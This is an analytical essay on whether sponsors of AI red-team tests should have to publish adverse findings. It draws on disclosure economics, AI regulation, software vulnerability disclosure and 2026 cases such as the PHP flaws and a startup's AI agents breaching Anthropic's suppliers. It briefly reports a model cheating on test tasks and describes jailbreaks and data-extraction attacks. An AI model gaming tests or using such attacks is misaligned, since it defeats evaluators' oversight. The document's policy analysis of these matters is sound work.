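The experiments and drug trials in earlier sections strongly support the claim that voluntary release favours the sponsor. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* adds that when a small share of buyers naively assume every product is very safe, profits rise for safer and less safe products alike, and the incentive to disclose weakens. Some sponsors do allow bad news to be published, as OpenAI did when it approved METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on test tasks, but a law would matter for those that don't.

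Delay and redaction work well if the sponsor can fix the flaw, but less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies and some may never get a fix. Even a bare statement that someone broke the safeguard shows attackers that an attack is worth trying. Many would have tried anyway, so this risk justifies occasional exceptions to compulsory release rather than general secrecy.

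Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that once a finding exists, publishing it is usually better than hiding it. But a law requiring release may change how many findings there are, because a sponsor can avoid publishing bad news by not looking for any.

### Would sponsors test less?

Polinsky and Shavell built a model of this problem. Each company sells a product whose risk it doesn't know, and can pay to find out. The cost differs between companies, and customers can't see which ones have tested. If release is voluntary, a company with bad results can withhold them and pass for one that never tested. Compulsory release prevents this, because only a company that didn't test can stay silent.

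An invented example with 100 AI developers shows how this affects testing. Half of their safeguards have a serious flaw, and a test always finds it. A developer earns $25 million if customers know that its safeguard is sound, $9 million if they think there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and $1 million if they know it is flawed. These profits assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Test costs are spread evenly between zero and $20 million.

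When release is compulsory, a developer that tests has an even chance of earning $25 million or $1 million, an average of $13 million. A developer that doesn't test earns $9 million, so the test is worth $4 million. Only the 20 developers who can get a test for less than that will pay for one. In general, if h is the expected harm from the product and π(h) is the profit when customers expect that harm, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where E is the average.

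When release is voluntary, about 49 developers test. Roughly half of them find no flaw and publish the result, while the others stay silent, as do the 51 that didn't test. Customers put the chance of a flaw in a silent developer's safeguard at about 66%, so a silent developer earns about $5.6 million. A developer that tests now has an even chance of earning $25 million or $5.6 million, while one that doesn't test is certain to earn $5.6 million, so a test is worth about $9.7 million. The value of a test has risen because the developer can hide a bad result and because customers suspect everyone who is silent, which makes not testing less profitable.

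Compulsory release thus cuts the number of tests from 49 to 20, but the public learns of ten flaws instead of none, and of ten sound safeguards instead of 24. Profits plus customers' benefits, minus the harm and the cost of testing, are about $1.2 million higher per developer under compulsory release. With other numbers, they could be lower. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, because the additional good news under voluntary release is sometimes worth more than the bad news that companies hide. They found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

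Their model leaves out repairs, which matter a great deal for AI. In the model, a company that finds a flaw can only publish it or hide it, whereas an AI developer can often strengthen a safeguard before launch. A secret test may therefore have benefits that the model doesn't count. But the chance to make repairs also gives developers less reason to fear publication. A report that a red team broke the safeguard in April and failed to break the new version in May will drive away fewer customers than news of a flaw that nobody can fix.

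### When the effect appears

In the model, compulsory release discourages testing if companies aren't liable for the harm their products do, or are liable only for negligence. A company that takes the care the law requires isn't negligent, so its customers still bear the harm and react to bad news.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation, so news of a flaw doesn't reduce sales, and companies test equally often whether or not disclosure is compulsory. But this works only if the company can pay. An attack planned with an AI model's help could cause more damage than the developer is worth, so strict liability would probably reduce the difference in testing without removing it.

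Not all other models reach the same conclusion. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure encourages people to gather too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. In the example with 100 developers, a test result is worth at most $8 million to a developer and its customers together, but under voluntary release some developers spend more than $9 million to get one, hoping for good news they can advertise.

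Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), however, show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that voluntary disclosure can be more efficient than compulsory disclosure when owners already know more than buyers do before they investigate. AI developers fit this description fairly well, because their engineers often suspect where a safeguard is weak. Under a compulsory rule, the developers who expect the worst news have the most reason not to test.

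Raising the penalty for hiding a result may not help either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. If so, a fine paid to the government, or a ban on selling the system, should not discourage disclosure in the same way.

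### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require them to disclose what they know. A developer that has to test can't avoid bad findings by not testing, so a duty to publish no longer reduces the number of findings.

Real regulators have less control over what gets tested. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI developer with a vague duty to test could likewise limit a red team to three days and one language. The duty therefore has to come with independent control of the test plan, or sponsors will run weaker tests instead of fewer.

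The duty to publish negative findings shouldn't apply to everyone. In the example, forcing a developer to spend $20 million on a result worth at most $8 million would be wasteful. The duty is easier to justify for the few systems that could seriously harm people who never bought them, a kind of harm the example leaves out.

A regulator also has to find out whether a company holds a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, since it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. They assume that a private auditor can't certify that a company has never tested its product.

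### Candour, lawsuits and misreading

Critics of compulsory release also worry that honest developers will look worse than silent ones. Suppose two developers each have ten flaws in their safeguards. One hires a strong red team and publishes the seven flaws it finds, while the other hires a weak team and publishes the two it finds. A hurried customer will prefer the second developer.

A law that applies to every developer prevents any of them from publishing nothing, but it still rewards weak testing unless the reports also state how hard each team tried. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with audits. If only some companies take part, the responsible ones pay for audits while less careful rivals make the same claims without that expense. This is a much better reason to bind all developers to the same rule than to let them all withhold their findings.

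Developers' lawyers worry that a published report will help someone sue. A report that a safeguard failed in March is useful evidence for a person harmed in June. But private reports can come out in court too, and a jury would probably think worse of a developer that had hidden one. Polinsky and Shavell point to litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which nondisclosure was itself an issue.

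Brundage and colleagues argue that a business can also use its reliance on a recognised audit to show in court that it took reasonable care. They want safe harbours, or legal protection, for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice, as long as this doesn't leave a gap in liability. A disclosure law could add that publishing a flaw is not in itself an admission of negligence. American federal courts already have a similar rule that a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The protection should end there, so that a developer that publishes a flaw and leaves it unfixed for a year can still lose in court.

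Readers may also misunderstand an adverse finding. If experts take 40 hours to break a safeguard, that may be an excellent result for a team that breaks most safeguards in two hours, but readers who don't know this may think the safeguard did badly. The tester can reduce the confusion by including such comparisons. Some readers will still misunderstand the finding, but readers also draw wrong conclusions when nothing is published, and those mistakes usually benefit sponsors with something to hide.

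### Refusing access

Companies could respond to compulsory release by turning outside testers away. This objection is strongest while testers need invitations to test unreleased models. That need helps explain why METR let companies leave its pilot silently.

Compulsory release depends on compulsory outside testing. If a law made outside testers publish everything but left outside testing optional, a developer that expected bad results could have its own staff do the tests instead. Extending the law to internal tests would help only a little, because they are so easy to hide. The penalty for refusing access to outside testers also has to be worse for the developer than a bad report. For example, a developer that can't sell its model until outsiders have tested it has little to gain by refusing them.

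### What current rules require

None of the four main sets of rules for advanced AI guarantees that the public will see an outside tester's adverse finding in full.

| Rules | Is outside testing required? | Who has to learn of an adverse finding? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exemptions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
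| California's SB 53 | No | The public, in summary, if the finding belongs to the developer's own risk assessment | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | The companies promise it | A committee of the company's own board | None |

Developers can voluntarily use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. These companies agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

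A company that signs the code must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include all evaluation results that bear on serious risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access that outside evaluators received, unless the evaluators give the AI Office that information themselves. The company can't redact anything from the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

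The public is entitled to much less. The company must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office receives the outside evaluators' reports where they are available, but existing confidentiality agreements still apply. A strict contract could therefore prevent the AI Office from seeing an evaluator's report, though the company would still have to report the results.

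The underlying law began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office has only recently gained the power to enforce it. According to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement starts one year after the law began to apply for new models and two years after for existing ones.

California's law relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. A developer can therefore comply without publishing an outside tester's report, or even hiring an outside tester.

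A developer also risks a fine if it breaks its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many important commitments used vague phrases such as "may consider".

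The law could make a good publication protocol enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason not to write one. A developer that promised in its framework to publish every outside finding could presumably be fined for hiding one, while a developer that promised nothing would face no such penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Developers must publish information about their safety measures and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A red team's success in a test wouldn't normally count as an incident. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could later ask developers for more.

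The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest and weakest of the four. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

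Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, with a vague reference to possible future laws. An auditor who found that a company's safeguards didn't work would report to that company's board, which could keep the finding secret without breaking the accord.

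### Between secrecy and full release

Lawmakers could require a public notice that a test took place, without requiring the result. This is cheap, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it. But it may discourage testing as much as full release does. In the example with 100 developers, customers who see a notice and no result will conclude that the test found a flaw. The developer then earns $1 million, as if it had published the flaw, so only 20 developers will test. If many readers are too trusting to draw that conclusion, the notice discourages fewer tests, but those readers also learn less from it. A notice is a sensible minimum for tests that will happen anyway, but it doesn't solve the problem of sponsors who prefer not to test.

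If only a regulator receives the full report, customers don't see the negative findings, so sales don't fall and about 49 developers still test. The regulator then learns of about 24 flaws, compared with the ten that come to light under compulsory publication. This advantage shrinks if the regulator can stop a developer from selling a flawed system, because developers will again have a reason to avoid testing. A regulator without that power can do much less with what it learns, so reporting to a regulator also works best with a duty to test.

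Outsiders would still have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them. Researchers could expose the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA published its reviews. An AI regulator could at least publish yearly figures for each developer, such as the number of tests, successful attacks and unresolved flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted version for the public and a full report for the company's leadership and, in some cases, regulators.

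A third possibility is automatic release after a fixed period. Patent offices publish most patent applications 18 months after filing. For the main findings of an AI test, 18 months is far too long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, so many customers would have stopped using the tested model before the findings appeared. But the delay could suit passages that a sponsor has removed from a report as trade secrets, because trade secrets lose value with time. The sponsor would have to apply for any extension and give a reason, such as a flaw that still has no fix. If it forgot to apply or went out of business, the passages would still be released.

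Compulsory publication of the main findings is easier to justify in Europe than in the United States. Companies that follow the EU code already have to admit outside evaluators and report the results to the AI Office, so they could not easily respond to a duty to publish by testing less. In California and New York, developers can choose not to have outside tests, so the same duty could lead them to commission fewer tests and leave the public with fewer findings. Those states would do better to require outside testing of the most capable models before they require publication, or at the same time.

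## How security disclosure works and how far it carries over

Security researchers have published adverse findings about software for decades, mostly without being legally required to. They usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor about a flaw first and the public once it is fixed or a set period has passed. A publication protocol can borrow much of this practice, especially deadlines that don't depend on the company's consent. But coordinated disclosure deals with single flaws that a vendor can patch, and adversarial tests often produce other kinds of findings.

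### From discovery to publication

A flaw in ordinary software typically goes through these steps:

1. A researcher finds the flaw, works out how to reproduce it and reports it privately to the vendor.
2. If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor.
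3. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.
4. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft of its public note to the vendor and the researcher for comments.
5. On the agreed date, the vendor releases the patch and the parties publish their advisories.
6. Users install the patch, or don't.

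CERT/CC decides what appears on its own website, but the researcher still owns the finding. If a vendor stops answering, some researchers give notice and publish on their own. The vendor gets time to prepare but cannot block publication.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and a deadline

Some vendors would prefer to keep a flaw secret forever, or at least until a patch exists. Most attackers won't find a particular flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users for a while. But a few attackers may already know about it, and users who haven't heard of the flaw won't know to switch off the affected program. A vendor under no pressure may also delay the repair for years.

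Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish everything immediately. Users can then protect themselves and the vendor has to hurry, but attackers also get the details before there is a patch.

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and waiting for a patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Neither side was happy with the policy. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he admitted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy everyone.

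The deadline still stands in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but other organisations have chosen longer ones.

| Organisation | When details become public | What can happen earlier |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | After 45 days, patch or no patch, though vendors can negotiate | Publication, if attackers are already using the flaw |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | After 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that arrives within the 90 | A notice within about a week that a report exists |
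| VulnCheck, a security company | After 120 days, or when the vendor publishes an advisory | Details for VulnCheck's own customers |

Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the 90-day rule in a statement that goes to the vendor with every report. If the vendor releases a patch within 90 days, the details come out 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. For example, the details come out on day 50 if the patch is released on day 20, and on day 115 if it is released on day 85. If there is no patch within 90 days, the details come out on day 90.

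VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the company warn its customers while the vendor is still working on a patch. This helps customers defend themselves, but it also makes a subscription more valuable the longer everyone else has to wait.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began announcing its reports of security flaws almost as soon as it made them. Willis (2025) explains that when a chip maker fixes a flaw, the companies that build phones with the chip may take a long time to pass the fix on, which leaves users exposed in the meantime. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of these early notices, gives no technical details. One entry shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

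A notice under Google Project Zero's revised disclosure policy resembles an announcement that an adversarial test has taken place, with a date for the result. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

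### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after those flaws became public, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a company that ran a flaw database. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

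Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of patching a given flaw on any day. Half of such flaws would still be unpatched after 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the time until half are patched falls to about 27 days.

The study measured the effect of disclosure itself, but a deadline works mainly through the threat of disclosure. The threat might be less effective, or it might be nearly as effective without exposing anyone. Project Zero's own figures suggest that the threat works. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may respond faster to Google than to a student with the same bug.

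Publication can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that when a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Even a vendor that publishes only the patch discloses the flaw to anyone skilled enough to find it by comparing the program before and after.

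### What the EU requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of this custom into law. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies must also inform affected users.

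From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about flaws they have fixed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty would rarely require a sponsor to disclose the result of an adversarial test. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A red team has permission, so the sponsor need not report a flaw the team finds until there is such evidence of an attack.

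### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on other people's servers. The case shows why deadlines are useful and how hard it has become to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one flaw that PHP's developers first saw signs of in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew of a working attack, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

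The security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported another attack on 24 August. The fix then became the foundation's top priority, and the patch was ready 71 days after Calif's report. Outside pressure probably helped, but so did the proof that the flaw was dangerous, which the team had lacked in 2024. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired on 25 September, almost four weeks before the patch, and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 9 November.

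The parties kept the flaws under embargo, agreeing to say nothing about them until a set time. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they wanted patches ready at disclosure because AI models can now write attacks on new flaws so quickly. Close to 100 vendors knew about the flaws during the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation.

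The embargo failed in its last few days. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that rumours spread on social media and that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. People kept sharing the video after Calif deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* covers someone who says they didn't know of any restrictions. The foundation scheduled the release a day earlier than planned, but couldn't make it any sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix.

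Then Chainguard, a company that supplies secure builds of open-source software, published its fixed version of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the early release by saying that the flaw was easy to find, a lot of information was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. He said the disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit.

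The evidence doesn't settle which of them was right. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but an attempt can fail, and the foundation had identified no functional exploit by the release. Barnes sides with the foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it. That seems right as a general rule. The foundation also complained that attackers could study Chainguard's build while most users were still waiting for a patch.

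It is hard to say how much harm resulted from those six hours. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reported that mass activity by attackers began soon after the official release. Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

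According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw independently, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. If a product's name is enough of a hint, even a notice like Project Zero's may help attackers. The danger is smaller for products that attackers already search constantly, as they presumably do with Apple's.

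### How long a secret can last

Embargoes are under strain because a leak becomes more likely as more companies know about a flaw. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten companies and about 63% with 100.

The second concerns rediscovery. If there is a 0.2% chance each day that an outsider finds the same flaw, the flaw has an 84% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the chance of it staying secret drops to 16% for 90 days and 40% for 45 days. These daily rates are invented, but Calif and OpenAI did report the same problem on the same day.

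Shorter deadlines, the obvious response, only help if vendors can keep up. AI-assisted research has also flooded the PHP team with reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

A publication protocol that lets the sponsor delay a report while it fixes a flaw faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since only two organisations may know about the flaw. The protocol should still state what ends the delay early. A leak of the method or a confirmed attack would justify ending it, but failed probing would not. The protocol should also name who decides, which might have prevented the quarrel between Chainguard and the foundation.

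### Cathedral and Anthropic

Also in October 2026, a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find flaws and follow its rules. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software from other suppliers and, in less than 12 hours, found paths to meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages.

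Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two companies agree on roughly that much.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent of its activity. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both statements could be true, because a researcher can look at very little and still leave some of it out of the report.

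Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about what the break-in means. In its draft report, Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for every company in America, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Each has an interest in its own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, while Anthropic needs to reassure its customers.

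The Washington Post, which first reported the story, asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to read the draft. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications are a risk for companies everywhere but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Readers learned of two facts that favour Anthropic only because the company publicised them. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, without success. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the Post its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward. A report under a good protocol would have included the failed attack on Anthropic's own software as well as the successful one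 on its suppliers' software.

Anthropic wrote the programme's rules, was the target of the attack, and then accused the researchers of breaking those rules. It may well be right, but outsiders can't check. If Cathedral had given a third party a complete log of its agents' actions, a referee could have compared the log with what Cathedral told Anthropic. The rules should also cover suppliers, because a company's permission to attack its own systems doesn't normally extend to someone else's software.

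### Disclosure and a publication protocol, point by point

| | Coordinated disclosure | Publication protocol |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | When someone finds a flaw | When the parties agree on a test |
| Who sets the terms | Usually the finder or coordinator, in a standing policy | The sponsor and tester, in a contract |
| If the attack fails | Nobody reports anything | The tester reports what it tried |
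| If the company doesn't respond | Details come out at the deadline | The report comes out on its release date |
| Main reason for delay | Writing and installing a patch | Correcting errors, settling redactions and fixing flaws |
| What readers learn | That a certain flaw existed | How the system held up against a stated effort |
| Who needs a warning | Every vendor whose product has the flaw | The sponsor, and others if the attack works on their systems too |

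Someone who finds a software flaw without a contract can set the disclosure deadline alone. But when a contract comes before the test, the public can learn that the test is under way before anyone knows the result. In coordinated disclosure, there is nothing to announce until someone has found a flaw.

Disclosure also leaves out null findings. If 30 researchers examine a program and none finds a flaw, the public record is the same as if nobody had looked. Readers therefore can't judge how well a safeguard resists attack from a list of its disclosed flaws, even a complete one.

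### Flaws without a patch

A disclosure deadline assumes that the vendor can write a patch and that users can install it. That assumption is only partly true even of software. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. The PHP project no longer supports versions older than 8.2, and an analysis found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions past their end of life.

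AI models are harder to patch than software. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, the customary delay for software flaws. But they warned that blocking one attack doesn't necessarily fix the weakness behind it. The model had still memorised the data, and another prompt might bring it out. When a developer reports that it has fixed a jailbreak, it may likewise have blocked only the wording that the testers used.

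Hardware flaws can be even harder to fix, because fixing them may mean replacing millions of objects. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found serious weaknesses in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in travel cards and building passes. In 2008, the chip's maker, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing. The court refused, reasoning that any damage came from the chip's shortcomings and not from the article.

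An English court took the opposite view in 2013. Some of the same researchers had broken the Megamos Crypto chip, which stops thieves from starting a car without its key, and had told the chip's maker about nine months before they meant to publish. Volkswagen, which used the chip, obtained an injunction, and the paper didn't appear until 2015, with one sentence removed. If that cut was enough to satisfy Volkswagen, a referee could probably have helped the parties agree on it much earlier.

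When no patch is possible, a delay instead gives users time to replace the product or add another protection, such as a guard at a door that used to rely on a card. The tester can then publish the finding at the deadline and hold back the working method for longer. The report should also tell readers whether the sponsor has fixed the flaw, blocked one way of exploiting it, or done nothing, because "addressed" could mean any of these.

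### One flaw, many developers

An attack on one AI model often works on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreaks on small open models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They told the companies before publishing.

A tester under contract may not be free to warn other developers about a flaw their models share. Suppose a red team working for one developer finds a jailbreak that would probably work on four other developers' models. Its confidentiality agreement may forbid it to tell them, and the developer that hired it has little commercial reason to help its rivals. The other four models would then stay exposed until the report came out, and perhaps afterwards if the developer had removed the method from the report.

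A protocol can avoid this by letting the tester warn other affected developers in confidence, without naming the sponsor. They should all have the same deadline, so the slowest can't hold up the rest. Each additional developer warned makes a leak more likely, as the PHP case showed, so the tester should warn only those whose models the attack seems likely to affect.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that vendors patched a flaw faster when more vendors shared it. This held even when the other vendors sold to different markets.

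### AI flaw reports and safe harbour

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure system designed for AI. Researchers would submit a standard flaw report that identifies the system and version, describes how to reproduce the problem, names the policy it violates, and estimates how serious and how common it is. Most software reports don't estimate how common a problem is, because a software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, while an AI model may give a dangerous answer once in 50 tries.

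Developers would run programmes to receive reports of harmful behaviour as well as security holes. A central body would pass each report on to everyone it might concern, much as CERT/CC does for software.

Researchers also need protection from the companies they investigate. Testing a safeguard usually means asking for things that a company's terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, because researchers can't finish their work without access.

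Companies have adopted parts of these proposals, mainly for security flaws:

- OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023 with legal protection for security researchers, but excluded problems with what its models say.
- Anthropic began an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024, so it does pay for some failures of a model's safeguards.
- Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that make an AI system leak data or take harmful actions, but leaves jailbreaks to its ordinary feedback channels.
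- HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research in January 2026. Its clients can choose whether to adopt it.

Government promises have similar gaps. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

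Safe harbour normally protects only researchers who follow the rules, and the company usually decides whether they did. In a dispute like the one between Cathedral and Anthropic, the researcher might lose that protection just when they needed it. Safe harbour would protect researchers better if an independent body judged whether they had acted in good faith, or if the company had to honour it until a court found a violation. Even then, it wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

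### How cryptographers publish breaks

Cryptography's publishing practices come closest to what adversarial tests need. Designers of a new encryption or signature scheme publish every detail except the secret keys and invite people to break it. When the US government chooses a cryptographic standard, researchers around the world attack the candidates for years, and a good attack is a respectable publication.

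HAWK, a recent example, was a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

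Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users needed time to replace it and publication could do little harm. The two years without a successful attack were good evidence, but only about what attackers could do at the time. A null finding can go out of date as attackers improve, even if the system stays the same.

Cryptographers also have a good way to publish attacks that fall short. Many ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers report how many rounds they can break. The AES cipher with 128-bit keys uses ten rounds, and the best published attacks that are much faster than guessing the key break seven. The full cipher remains unbroken, but readers can see how much margin is left and whether it is shrinking. Red teams could similarly attack a safeguard with some of its layers switched off and report how many layers they got through.

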